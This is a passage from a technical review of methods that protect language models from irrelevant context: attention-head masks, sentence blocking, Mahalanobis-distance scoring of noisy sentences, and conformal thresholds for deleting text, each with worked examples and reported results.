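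The ten-head mask's effect varied widely around its average. With eight extra paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 0.68 to 0.18, and the mask raised it to 0.47. With four extra paragraphs, accuracy was 0.44 with or without the mask. On PubMedQA, one irrelevant abstract happened to raise the accuracy of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, from 0.62 to 0.66, and the mask then lowered it to 0.57. The reported average recovery on PubMedQA is 63.3%, but the accuracies listed for the individual conditions give 45.3%, which would make the average over the four tasks 52.4%.

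It is unclear how the mask achieves these gains. On the factual questions, irrelevant texts lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by about 1.5 when they were short and 1.9 when they were long. Masking the ten heads raised it by only 0.009 and 0.015, less than 1% of the loss. Accuracy and logits don't always change together, and the tasks differ, but the gap is large enough that the 56.9% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

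The change in logits may be small partly because the question comes after the irrelevant text in these prompts, so its tokens already carry information from that text when the last position attends to them. An experiment on the middle third of the layers is consistent with this explanation. Replacing every head's output at the last position with its output from a clean run restored 54% to 61% of the logit that Llama-3.1-8B had lost. Masking those heads' attention to the context, without replacing their outputs, raised no model's logit by more than 0.17. Replacing the outputs is not a usable defence, because it requires a clean run and also removed 68% of the benefit that Llama gained from useful context.

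### Limits of the head mask

The main tests cover four base models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Base models haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants, so the results may not carry over to the models most people use. The researchers also compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. The two shared only some of the selected heads, and the ten-head mask slightly lowered the right answer's logit in the tuned version when the irrelevant texts were long. Much larger models and encoder-decoders would need separate tests.

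Selecting the heads requires a set of questions, each with and without irrelevant context. Applying the mask requires access to the model's attention, which a text interface does not provide. The operator must also specify which positions hold the context.

The most serious limit of the mask is that it does not distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. When the prompt contained both an irrelevant text and one that stated the answer, masking a related set of twenty heads across the whole context lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Retrieval systems routinely face this mixture. A separate detector, such as a classifier that reads the model's early layers, would have to mark the irrelevant part, and an operator who knows which part that is can also delete it.

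### Deleting or blocking a known sentence

In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) compared these options on medical exam questions. They gave each case an extra, irrelevant sentence that hinted at a wrong answer. In one example, the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and one wrong option is "teardrop cells". The table shows the average accuracy of four open models, which was about 65% without the extra sentence.

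| Treatment | Sentence hints at a wrong answer | Sentence hints at the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Fixed set of heads switched off | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Added sentence blocked in every head | 64.4% | 65.0% |

Switching off the heads made the models avoid whatever answer the sentence hinted at, even when it was right. Blocking the sentence brought accuracy back to about 65% whether the hint was right or wrong, as one would expect if the sentence had no effect. This does not refute *The Intrusion Pathway*, because Hong and colleagues chose their heads by a different method and switched off 83 to 250 of them entirely, while the intrusion mask only restricts what about ten heads can attend to. Their result does show why a head mask needs testing with helpful context as well as with noise.

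Deleting the added sentence and blocking it gave Llama-3.1-8B the same accuracy, within the margin of error. This makes sense for a decoder-only model, because if no later token can attend to a sentence in any layer, the sentence can affect the answer only through the gap it leaves in the position numbers the model uses to track word order.

Blocking a single sentence instead of deleting it makes a negligible difference, but the difference may matter for long passages. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put 30,000 masked tokens between the information needed for a task and the question. Two open models lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task, even though they could attend only to the relevant text. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone hurts performance.

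Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that reading. In Liu's test, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a four-digit code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Its accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when it could attend to the filler and 0.48 to 0.54 when a mask hid the filler. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between the positions of the visible tokens, which models never see in training. The retrieval tests use one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, so they do not rule out a separate effect of length on reasoning. Either way, deletion is the better choice for long passages, because it shortens the input and closes the gap.

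Blocking has an advantage when the system does not yet know which sentence to remove. EXCISE blocks each sentence in turn, picks the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer, and checks whether that sentence fits the rest of the case. If it does not fit, EXCISE returns the answer the model gave with that sentence blocked, so no further run is needed. This raised accuracy by 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with an added sentence and lowered it by 1.5 to 2.1 points on clean ones. For n sentences, EXCISE needs 3n + 1 passes through the model. A typical case needs about 25 passes, which took 0.7 to 0.8 seconds instead of 0.04.

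| | Delete the text | Block it in every head | Mask about ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Attention in every layer | Attention in the chosen heads, and paired data to choose them |
| Extra cost once the span is known | Recompute from the deletion onwards | Recompute from the span onwards, unless a trial run already did so | Almost none if the mask is in place from the start |
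| Correcting a mistake | Restore the text and rerun | Lift the block and rerun | Lift the mask and rerun |
| Information lost in the meantime | The whole span | The whole span | Part of its influence |

The table lists the access and overhead for the removal step alone. A detector that reads hidden states needs access to the model even if the filter then deletes plain text.

In principle, blocking can also be partial, which would be useful when the detector's confidence is low. Hong and colleagues' method can reduce attention to a sentence instead of cutting it off, and they tuned the strength for five models. Complete blocking worked best for four of them, and cutting attention to 1% of its normal level worked best for the fifth. A head mask does less harm when the detector wrongly marks a sentence as noise, because most heads can still use the sentence. But its mistakes are harder to notice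 than those of deletion, because an operator can spot an important sentence in a list of deleted sentences but not in a list of masked heads.

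## Scoring sentences by their distance from the training data

A filter that deletes text needs a score for each piece of it. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), calculated from the vectors of the encoder's first pass, is an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which rises as a text looks less like the model's training data. Ren and colleagues adapted RMD from earlier work on classifiers to recognize whole documents from an unfamiliar source, and Krishna and colleagues adapted it again to find noisy sentences within a document.

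### Calculating RMD

The preparation happens once for each model and kind of document. Ren and colleagues ran 10,000 articles from the summarizer's own training data through the encoder and averaged each article's final-layer vectors into a single vector z. They calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these averaged vectors, which define a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. They did the same with 10,000 documents from C4, a large public collection of English web text, to get a background mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀.

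To score a new text, the method averages its vectors in the same way, measures how far the result is from each Gaussian, and subtracts:

MD_in(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

MD₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

RMD(z) = MD_in(z) − MD₀(z)

Here z − μ is the difference between the new text and the average in-domain text, and the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. The covariance Σ measures how much the vectors vary in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which in-domain texts vary a lot. A difference of 5 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but 25 where it is 1. A negative RMD means the text looks more like the training data than like general web text, and a positive RMD means the opposite.

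RMD is closely related to a comparison of probabilities. If p_in(z) and p₀(z) are the densities that the two Gaussians assign to z, the formula for a Gaussian gives

RMD(z) = 2 ln( p₀(z) / p_in(z) ) + ln( |Σ₀| / |Σ| ),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance, a measure of how widely the vectors spread. Apart from the last term, which is the same for every text, RMD measures how much more probable the vector is as general web text than as in-domain text. The last term can be large, however. If the vectors have 1,000 components and the background's variance is 10% greater in every direction, it equals 1,000 × ln 1.1, or about 95. A text that is equally probable under both Gaussians then has an RMD of 95, so zero is not a natural dividing line between noise and clean text, and a filter has to find its threshold some other way.

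### Why the background distance helps

To see what the subtraction does, suppose the vectors have only two components and both covariances are the identity matrix, so the distances are squared Euclidean distances. The in-domain mean is (0, 0) and the background mean is (3, 0).

| Text | Vector | Distance from in-domain | Distance from background | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sentence | (0.5, 4) | 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 | 6.25 + 16 = 22.25 | −6 |
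| Noise | (3, 0) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9 |

Plain distance ranks the two wrongly because the clean sentence is farther from the in-domain mean than the noise is. The clean sentence is unusual only in its second component, which doesn't distinguish in-domain from background text. That component adds 16 to both distances, so the subtraction removes it. In this example, the formula simplifies to RMD = 6z₁ − 9, where z₁ is the first component.

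Real vectors have many more components, which makes the problem with plain distance worse. Suppose a vector has 1,000 components, each with a standard deviation of 1 for in-domain text, and noise differs from in-domain text only by a shift of 3 in one component. The plain distance of an in-domain text averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the shift adds only 9 to that average. Plain distance therefore separates noise from clean text with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. If the background has the same covariance and its mean matches that of the noise, the other 999 components cancel out of RMD, and its AUROC is 0.98.

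In its simplified form, RMD resembles logistic regression, which also gives each component a fixed weight and adds up the results. Ren and colleagues show that RMD reduces to a classifier of this form when the two covariances are equal. They estimate the covariances separately, so in practice RMD also contains squared terms and its boundary can be curved.

The squared terms matter for text that resembles neither group. In the example, a text at (−10, 0) is ten standard deviations from the in-domain mean but even farther from the background. Its RMD is therefore −69, and the method treats it as very typical of the training data. If the background's variance in the first direction is 4 instead of 1, the same text scores 57.75, while the clean sentence and the noise still rank correctly at −1.3 and 9. This is one reason to make the background data as general as possible, as Ren and colleagues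 recommend.

### Recognizing unfamiliar documents

Ren and colleagues tested the score on a PEGASUS summarizer fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles. They used the score to tell new XSum articles from documents in five other datasets. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom also contain news, so they are the hardest to tell apart from XSum. The other three contain forum posts and conversations. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset.

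| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance of the input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| RMD of the input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Logistic regression on the input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| RMD of the summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

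Subtracting the background made the most difference on the two news datasets. On conversations, plain distance was already close to perfect.

The table reports the perplexity of the summary the model wrote, which did worse than chance for CNN/DailyMail. The summarizer was on average more confident on articles from the unfamiliar publisher than on BBC articles, possibly because a stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted" is easy to predict once the model has begun it, regardless of the article's content. For a model that translates English into French, perplexity also had an AUROC below 0.5 on six of nine unfamiliar test sets.

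RMD can also score the summary, using Gaussians fitted to the decoder's vectors. On CNN/DailyMail, this worked better than scoring the input. The summary's score is less useful for filtering noise, because it can be computed only after the model has written the summary and does not show which part of the input caused the problem.

Logistic regression beat RMD by a wide margin on CNN/DailyMail, using the same vectors. Ren and colleagues still prefer RMD for deciding which outputs to trust, because it gives intermediate scores to news from other publishers, whereas the regression's scores for news and conversations largely overlap. This advantage may matter less for deleting noise. Krishna and colleagues report no detection results for logistic regression, so it is unclear which method would be better at finding noisy sentences.

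RMD failed on one of the nine translation test sets, a collection of legal texts. Its AUROC there was 0.389 with sentences from ParaCrawl, a web collection, as the background, so it tended to rate legal texts as more familiar than text like the model's training data. With C4, another web collection, the AUROC fell to 0.269. On the other eight sets, RMD scored between 0.80 and 0.97 with ParaCrawl, and changing the background made little difference.

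The legal texts do resemble the training data on the surface. Of their distinct words, 48.8% also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for a held-out sample of that data. The model also translated them better than any other test set, scoring 0.781 on BLEURT, a measure of translation quality, against 0.674 for the held-out sample. So RMD misidentified the source of the texts, but a system that relied on it would have translated them, and done so well. A dataset's source is an imperfect guide to whether a model can handle it, and AUROCs that use the source as the correct label have the same flaw.

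### From documents to sentences

A score for the whole document can show that it contains noise, but a filter must also locate the noise to remove it. Krishna and colleagues tried three ways of scoring smaller pieces of the document.

The leave-out-sentence score compares the document's RMD with and without the sentence s:

score(s) = RMD(document) − RMD(document without s).

A sentence gets a positive score if removing it lowers the document's relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). Ren and colleagues had already suggested using these scores to explain why a document looked unusual. In their example, a news article contained tweets with emoji, and the method gave the tweets positive scores and the article's own text negative ones.

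The leave-out-token score does the same with one token at a time. If implemented literally, both versions encode the document again for every deletion, so scoring every token in a 400-token document would take 401 passes.

The sentencewise score is simpler. The encoder processes the document once, and the method averages the vectors within each sentence and calculates RMD for each average. Because sentence averages are distributed differently from document averages, this version needs its own pair of Gaussians, one fitted to sentences from the training data and the other to sentences from C4.

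A leave-out score depends on the rest of the document, while a sentencewise score has a fixed reference point. In the two-component example, take a clean document of two equally long sentences whose first components are 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, which gives an RMD of −6. Without the second sentence, the RMD is −7.8, so that sentence gets a leave-out score of +1.8 even though it is clean. Its sentencewise score is −4.2, which is clearly in-domain. The leave-out score reflects how typical a sentence is of its document, and even a clean document has a least typical sentence. Long sentences also get larger leave-out scores, because removing them changes the average more.

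As a baseline, Krishna and colleagues scored each sentence by its log perplexity under GPT-2, given the preceding text. This score uses no information about the summarizer or its training data.

### How well the scores find noise

The table shows how well each score separated inserted tokens from original ones when half of the tokens were noise. For methods that score whole sentences, each token received its sentence's score. The figures are AUROCs, averaged over the four summarization datasets.

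| Score | Code | Emoji | Random sentences | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a token | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Leave out a sentence | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Sentencewise | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Leaving out single tokens worked worst of the three RMD scores overall, probably because one token carries little evidence. A bracket or the word "if" could belong to code or to an article, and only the neighbouring tokens show which. The two sentence scores were about equally good on average, but sentencewise scoring was better at finding code and random sentences, while leaving out sentences was better at finding emoji and web addresses. Krishna and colleagues chose the sentencewise score for their filter because it is simpler.

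These AUROCs pool the tokens of all documents in a dataset, so a clean sentence that scores higher than noise in another document lowers them. Within a single document, the sentencewise score's AUROC was slightly higher for three of the four kinds of noise, with 0.94 for both random sentences and web addresses. The pooled figures apply to a filter that uses the same threshold for every document.

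GPT-2 was reasonably good at finding random sentences and code but close to chance for emoji. The likely reason is that repetition makes noise less surprising. The baseline assumes that noise is surprising after clean text, but when half the document is noise, each new web address follows several others. GPT-2 also splits an emoji into several pieces, and the later pieces are easy to predict from the first. Perplexity filters with other designs and targets may do better, so this result counts only against this simple baseline.

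The experiment's design probably made the noise easier to find than it would be in practice. The random sentences and web addresses came from C4, which also supplied the text for the background Gaussian, though from different documents. For these two kinds of noise, the method was comparing the training data with the source of the noise. Code is a fairer test because it came from a separate collection of Python programs, and its sentencewise score of 0.89 suggests that the method generalizes. Emoji also came from elsewhere, but their sentencewise score was only 0.83.

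The inserted noise was also clearly separated from the article. In the examples that Krishna and colleagues print, each inserted address or line of code ends with a full stop, which helps the sentence splitter. In real documents, a web address may sit in the middle of a useful sentence, and the address and the text around it then get the same sentencewise score. Jing and colleagues found that sentence splitting can fail on scanned pages, which would make them harder still.

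The Gaussians describe sentences from clean documents, but during detection, nearby noise raises the scores of clean sentences. This narrows the gap between clean text and noise, making noise harder to detect. It suggests that detection should be easier when a document contains less noise than the 50% in this test, although the table cannot confirm this.

Finally, RMD takes no account of the user's question, so it cannot be expected to catch distractors such as the sentence about Max's books.

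### When one Gaussian does not fit

RMD assumes that in-domain vectors form a single cloud around their mean. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that this is false for text generators. When they plotted translation models' encoder vectors in two dimensions, the vectors formed several clusters. Classifiers avoid this problem by fitting one Gaussian for each class, but a text generator has no classes to divide the data by.

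A one-dimensional example illustrates the objection. Suppose half of the training data consists of sports reports near −5 and half of court reports near 5, each with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. A typical sports report has a distance of 25/26, or about 0.96, from this Gaussian. A text at 0 is five standard deviations from each group's mean, but its distance is 0, so it looks more typical than real reports typically do. Subtracting the background distance does not help. That distance is never negative, so the text's RMD cannot be above zero.

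Darrin and colleagues propose scores based on the probabilities a model gives each possible next token as it writes its output. One score measures how far these probabilities are from uniform. Another averages them over the whole output and compares that average with the most similar one from a set of in-domain examples, so it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed. The table compares the AUROCs of these scores with that of plain Mahalanobis distance.

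| Score | Unfamiliar language | Unfamiliar subject | Unfamiliar kind of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Comparison with equal chances | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Comparison with the nearest example | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Plain distance was clearly worse when the subject was unfamiliar, but it came second in the other two tests. The clusters therefore seem to be a real but moderate weakness. The comparison also leaves out RMD and scores whole inputs rather than single sentences. To locate a noisy sentence with output probabilities, a filter would have to regenerate the output without each sentence in turn, which is much slower than one pass through the encoder.

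Replacing the Gaussian with a nearest-neighbour score does not solve the problem either. Ren and colleagues tried scoring a text by the distance from its vector to the 1,000th closest vector in the training data, which works for any number of clusters. This did better than RMD on CNN/DailyMail (0.887 against 0.828) but worse on the other four datasets, including Newsroom (0.743 against 0.930).

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows a different weakness in averaging the vectors. In its toy example, a normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both texts average to about (0, 0), so no distance calculated from the average can distinguish them. AP-OOD replaces the average with several weighted averages and learns the weights from in-domain examples, while the language model stays frozen. If the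 weights are all equal and there are as many averages as components, AP-OOD reduces to plain Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the XSum test with 100,000 in-domain articles. At a threshold that accepted 95% of XSum articles, plain distance also accepted 92% of CNN/DailyMail articles, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. The AUROC was 0.69 for plain distance and 0.97 for AP-OOD. AP-OOD also outperformed RMD however many web texts the methods could use, up to 10,000. So the vectors contain a good deal of information that RMD discards.

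It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to noisy sentences. A sentence has far fewer tokens than an article, so averaging over them loses less information, and scoring each sentence separately may already capture part of the improvement. AP-OOD requires a short training run of 1,000 steps, whereas RMD needs only means and covariances. At inference, AP-OOD takes much less time than the encoder's forward pass.

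### What "in-domain" means for a general-purpose model

PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum has an obvious domain, BBC news, but a modern assistant does not. Hofmann and colleagues point out that companies often keep the training data of large language models secret, and that the data is so broad that examples outside it are hard to find. They add that training happens in several phases with different data, so it is unclear which phase should define what is normal.

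If an operator did have the pretraining data and fitted the in-domain Gaussian to a sample of it, code, web addresses and emoji would all be in-domain. The sample would also resemble the general web text used to fit the background Gaussian. As the two Gaussians become more alike, the two distances converge and RMD approaches zero for every text, so it can no longer distinguish one text from another.

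A more workable choice is to define the domain by the application. A company that uses a general model to summarize insurance claims could collect several thousand clean claims, fit one Gaussian to them and another to web text, and flag sentences that look more like the web text. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does something similar for a guardrail, a model that checks requests for harmful content, using the guardrail's training set as the in-domain data. It fits one mean for safe requests and one for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance, and flags a request as unfamiliar if it is far from both. Having two means also partly addresses the objection about clusters. Defining the domain this way becomes less useful as the application becomes more varied, and for an open-ended chatbot the original problem returns.

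Other recent work chooses reference examples by how well the model answered them. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even if the training data were available, a model would probably perform poorly on some of it. It therefore fits its Gaussian to token vectors from good answers, calculates a distance for each token of a new answer, and averages the distances instead of the vectors. One version uses plain distance and another uses RMD. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) fits one Gaussian to features of correct predictions and another to features of incorrect ones, and tests this approach on Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small Google model. Both methods are designed to predict whether an answer is right, which is a different task from finding noise in the input.

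Distance scores have a poor record at detecting hallucinations. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three decoder-only models, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama 2, with four datasets each. Plain Mahalanobis distance and RMD were each among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that, because the model produced the false answer itself, the answer's vectors need not look unusual. This explanation doesn't apply to inserted code or web addresses, so the result is little evidence about noise detection. But it shows that a good AUROC for unfamiliar documents is no evidence that RMD will work for another purpose.

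There is less evidence on decoder-only models and unusual inputs. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on such models but did not test this. Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual decoder-only model, to translate sentences into English. They tried to detect the German sentences, because BLOOMZ had no specific training in German. Plain distance reached an AUROC of 0.66, and their best score reached 0.71. Hofmann and colleagues report that AP-OOD also works on Pythia-160M, which is very small by current standards. RMD appears to have no published test for finding noisy sentences in the input of a large decoder-only model, the most important case today.

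Such a test would be harder to apply to larger models, because their vectors are longer and the number of covariance values grows with the square of the vector length. Vectors of 4,096 components, a common length for models with about 8 billion parameters, require about 8.4 million covariance values, which is a lot to estimate from 10,000 examples. With fewer examples than components, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance cannot be calculated. *TrajGuard* (2026), which looks for signs of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) in a model's hidden states, first reduces the vectors to the directions in which they vary most. It then applies shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler and more stable one.

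*TrajGuard* also replaces the background with a Gaussian fitted to malicious examples. A noise filter could do the same with samples of the expected noise, which would probably make it better at detecting that noise. But the operator would then need to know in advance what the noise will look like, and avoiding that requirement is the main advantage of RMD.

Which layer to use is another open question. *TrajGuard* selects eight layers by experiment, and *AdaptiveGuard* uses the second-to-last. The final layer works for PEGASUS but may be a poor choice in a decoder-only model, where it mainly serves to predict the next token, while an encoder's final layer represents the input text.

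In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so noise after a clean sentence doesn't change its score, but noise before it may make it look more suspicious. The opening sentence has no preceding context. Using a single pair of Gaussians for all sentences ignores these differences, and fitting separate pairs for different positions would require more examples.

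## Setting the deletion threshold and measuring what is recovered

RMD scores each sentence, and the filter deletes those that score above a threshold. The threshold needs to be low enough to remove noise but high enough to keep useful sentences. Krishna and colleagues got their best results from a threshold that depends only on clean text.

### The 99th-percentile rule

The operator scores a large set of clean sentences, finds the score that 99% of them fall below, and deletes every higher-scoring sentence from a new document. This requires no sample of the noise, so the rule also covers unexpected kinds of noise. Because the threshold is a percentile, it adjusts automatically to the range of scores in each model.

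Krishna and colleagues compared six thresholds. Three were fixed scores (0, 200 and 500), two were the 95th and 99th percentiles of clean scores, and one was the score with the best F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on a validation set with labelled noise. With a threshold of 0, the filter improved some summaries but made others worse by deleting useful text. A threshold of 500 did almost no harm, but it left so much noise that the gains were small. The 99th percentile gave the largest average improvement and rarely did harm. The F1 threshold lowered quality in many cases, even though it was the only one that used examples of the noise.

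The percentile rule is nearly the same as a method from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that sets thresholds with guaranteed error rates. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), an operator with n clean scores should use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new clean sentence then has a probability of at most α of scoring above the threshold. For 10,000 sentences and α = 0.01, k is 9,901. With fewer than 99 sentences, k is larger than n, so no score in the set can guarantee a 1% error rate.

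The guarantee holds on average over all the clean sets the operator might have collected. The share of clean text the filter actually deletes varies around 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for a set of 200 sentences and 0.1 for a set of 10,000. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives an upper bound on the error rate that holds for all thresholds at once, at a confidence level the operator chooses, so the operator can look at the error rates before picking a threshold.

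All these guarantees assume that new clean sentences resemble the ones that set the threshold. Setting the threshold with the same sentences used to fit the Gaussian breaks this assumption, because the Gaussian fits those sentences more closely than new ones. With vectors of 1,000 components and 10,000 sentences, the fitted sentences have an average squared distance of 1,000, while new sentences from the same source average about 1,111. A threshold based on the fitted sentences would therefore be too low.

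Noise also breaks the assumption, because it raises the scores of the clean sentences around it. In a noisy document, the filter probably deletes more than 1% of the clean text. Gradual changes in the input cause a similar problem, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests recalculating the threshold from recent data to deal with them. It also describes setting a separate threshold for each group of inputs. An operator who handles both sports reports and court reports could use this to keep the errors from falling mostly on one group.

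### Why tuning for F1 deletes too much

A theorem in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) probably explains why the F1 threshold did badly. If a filter's scores are the true probabilities that each sentence is noise, it maximizes F1 by deleting every sentence whose score is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. F1 is never above 1, so this cutoff is never above 0.5. A filter with a best F1 of 0.8 has a cutoff of 0.4, so it deletes even sentences that have a 60% chance of being clean. If the scores contain no information, the filter maximizes its expected F1 by deleting everything.

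If half of a document is noise, deleting everything gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A cautious filter that removes 49% of the noise with a precision of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.66, even though it leaves nearly all of the article for the model to summarize.

Weighing the harm from each type of error gives a more sensible threshold. If deleting a clean sentence does c times as much harm as keeping a noisy one, the filter should delete a sentence only when its probability of being noise is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 for c = 4. Lipton and colleagues note that this threshold depends only on the relative harm of the two errors, whereas the F1 threshold changes with how well the filter does on the other sentences.

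The summary results confirm that deleting clean text is a more serious error than leaving noise in. Krishna and colleagues compared the filter's precision and recall with the change in summary quality at the three fixed thresholds, across all their datasets, noise types, noise levels and model sizes. When precision was below about 0.7, quality usually fell, even if the filter had found almost all the noise.

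The figure of 0.7 should not be treated as a general limit, because the damage at a given precision depends on how much noise there is:

share of clean text deleted = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × noise share/(1 − noise share).

For an operator whose documents are mostly clean, the share of clean text deleted is a better measure than precision, because precision falls as noise becomes rarer. A filter that deletes 60% of the noise and 1% of the clean text has a precision of 0.98 when half the text is noise, 0.76 when 5% is, and 0.38 when 1% is. The same precision can also correspond to very different losses of clean text. With perfect recall and a precision of 0.7, a filter deletes 43% of the clean text when half the document is noise, but only 5% when a tenth of it is.

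### How much quality the filter recovered

Krishna and colleagues report the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L before and after filtering at 50% noise. These scores are enough to calculate recovery fractions.

| Dataset, model and noise | Clean | Noisy | Filtered | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, medium, web addresses | 35.18 | 26.87 | 33.97 | 85% |
| SAMSum, large, random sentences | 41.63 | 31.85 | 38.58 | 69% |
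| CNN/DailyMail, small, code | 31.96 | 25.27 | 23.37 | −28% |

In the XSum example, noise lowered the score by 8.31 points, and the filter restored 7.10 of them. In the CNN/DailyMail example, noise lowered the score by 6.69 points, and the filter lowered it by another 1.90.

The next table gives the recovery fraction for each dataset and noise type, calculated from scores averaged over the three model sizes.

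| Dataset | Code | Emoji | Random sentences | Web addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 60% | 90% | 66% | 81% |
| SAMSum | 74% | −19% | 71% | 81% |
| Reddit TIFU | 50% | 42% | 74% | 35% |
| CNN/DailyMail | −8% | 19% | 19% | 31% |

The filter recovered more than half the loss in 9 of the 16 pairs, although the figure for code on Reddit TIFU was only 50.4%. Over all pairs and model sizes, noise lowered scores by an average of 4.0 points and the filter restored 2.3, or 57%. This share was similar for the small, medium and large models (59%, 55% and 58%) but varied by dataset, from 72% on XSum to 6% on CNN/DailyMail.

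Filtering made the score worse in 6 of the 48 combinations of dataset, noise type and model size. Four of those involved emoji and changes of at most 0.21 points, which are too small to mean much. Even a change this small can produce a large negative recovery fraction. For the large model on CNN/DailyMail with emoji, the fraction is −27%, almost the same as in the code example above, but filtering worsened the score by only 0.09 points.

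The other two failures are more serious. With code in CNN/DailyMail articles, filtering lowered the small model's score by 1.90 points and the medium model's by 0.88, but raised the large model's by 1.39. Deleting only code would have brought the articles closer to their clean versions, so the filter probably deleted useful sentences too. The code may have pushed those sentences' scores above the threshold.

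It is unclear how well these results apply elsewhere. Krishna and colleagues inserted all the noise artificially, tested only PEGASUS models, and ran each experiment once. The large differences between datasets are probably real, since they appear across several noise types and model sizes, but repeating the experiments with newly drawn noise could easily move a pair such as code noise on Reddit TIFU below one half.

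### The cost on clean documents

A deployed filter also processes clean documents, where it can only do harm. If it deletes 1% of clean sentences, and deletes each one independently of the others, the probability that a document of 30 sentences loses at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26.

With the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean-sentence scores, a clean document of 10 sentences has a 10% chance of losing at least one, and a clean document of 100 sentences has a 63% chance. A threshold at the 95th percentile would do much more damage, since 79% of clean 30-sentence documents would lose at least one sentence.

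The 26% figure assumes that sentence scores are independent, which is probably false. Sentences in the same document share a subject and style, and the encoder mixes information between them, so high scores are likely to occur together. Fewer than 26% of the documents would then lose a sentence, but those that did would tend to lose several. In the extreme case, the filter would delete 1% of documents completely and leave the rest unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes another source of dependence. The filter compares all new texts with the same set of clean scores, so if those scores happen to be unusually low, errors become more common in all the new texts.

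Krishna and colleagues give no scores for clean documents after filtering, so the cost in summary quality is unknown. It matters most when noise is rare. If a share q of the documents is noisy, filtering gains G points on each of those, and it loses C points on each clean one, then the filter is worth using when

q × G > (1 − q) × C.

With an average gain of 2.3 points and a hypothetical loss of 0.1, more than about 4% of the documents would have to be noisy for deletion to produce a net gain. The 2.3-point gain was measured on documents that were half noise. With less noise, there is less to recover, so the break-even share would be higher.

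### Truncation and length

Cutting off long inputs can exaggerate how much damage a filter repairs. Suppose a model accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and noise doubles an article from 800 tokens to 1,600. The model then receives only about 512 tokens of the article. After filtering, it receives all 800, so part of any improvement may come from restoring the end of the article.

Krishna and colleagues left out long documents to avoid this effect, so the low recovery on CNN/DailyMail applies only to the shortest 26% of its test articles. In the longer articles, noise would also have caused text to be cut off, and the filter would have restored some of it, so the benefit in practice could be larger.

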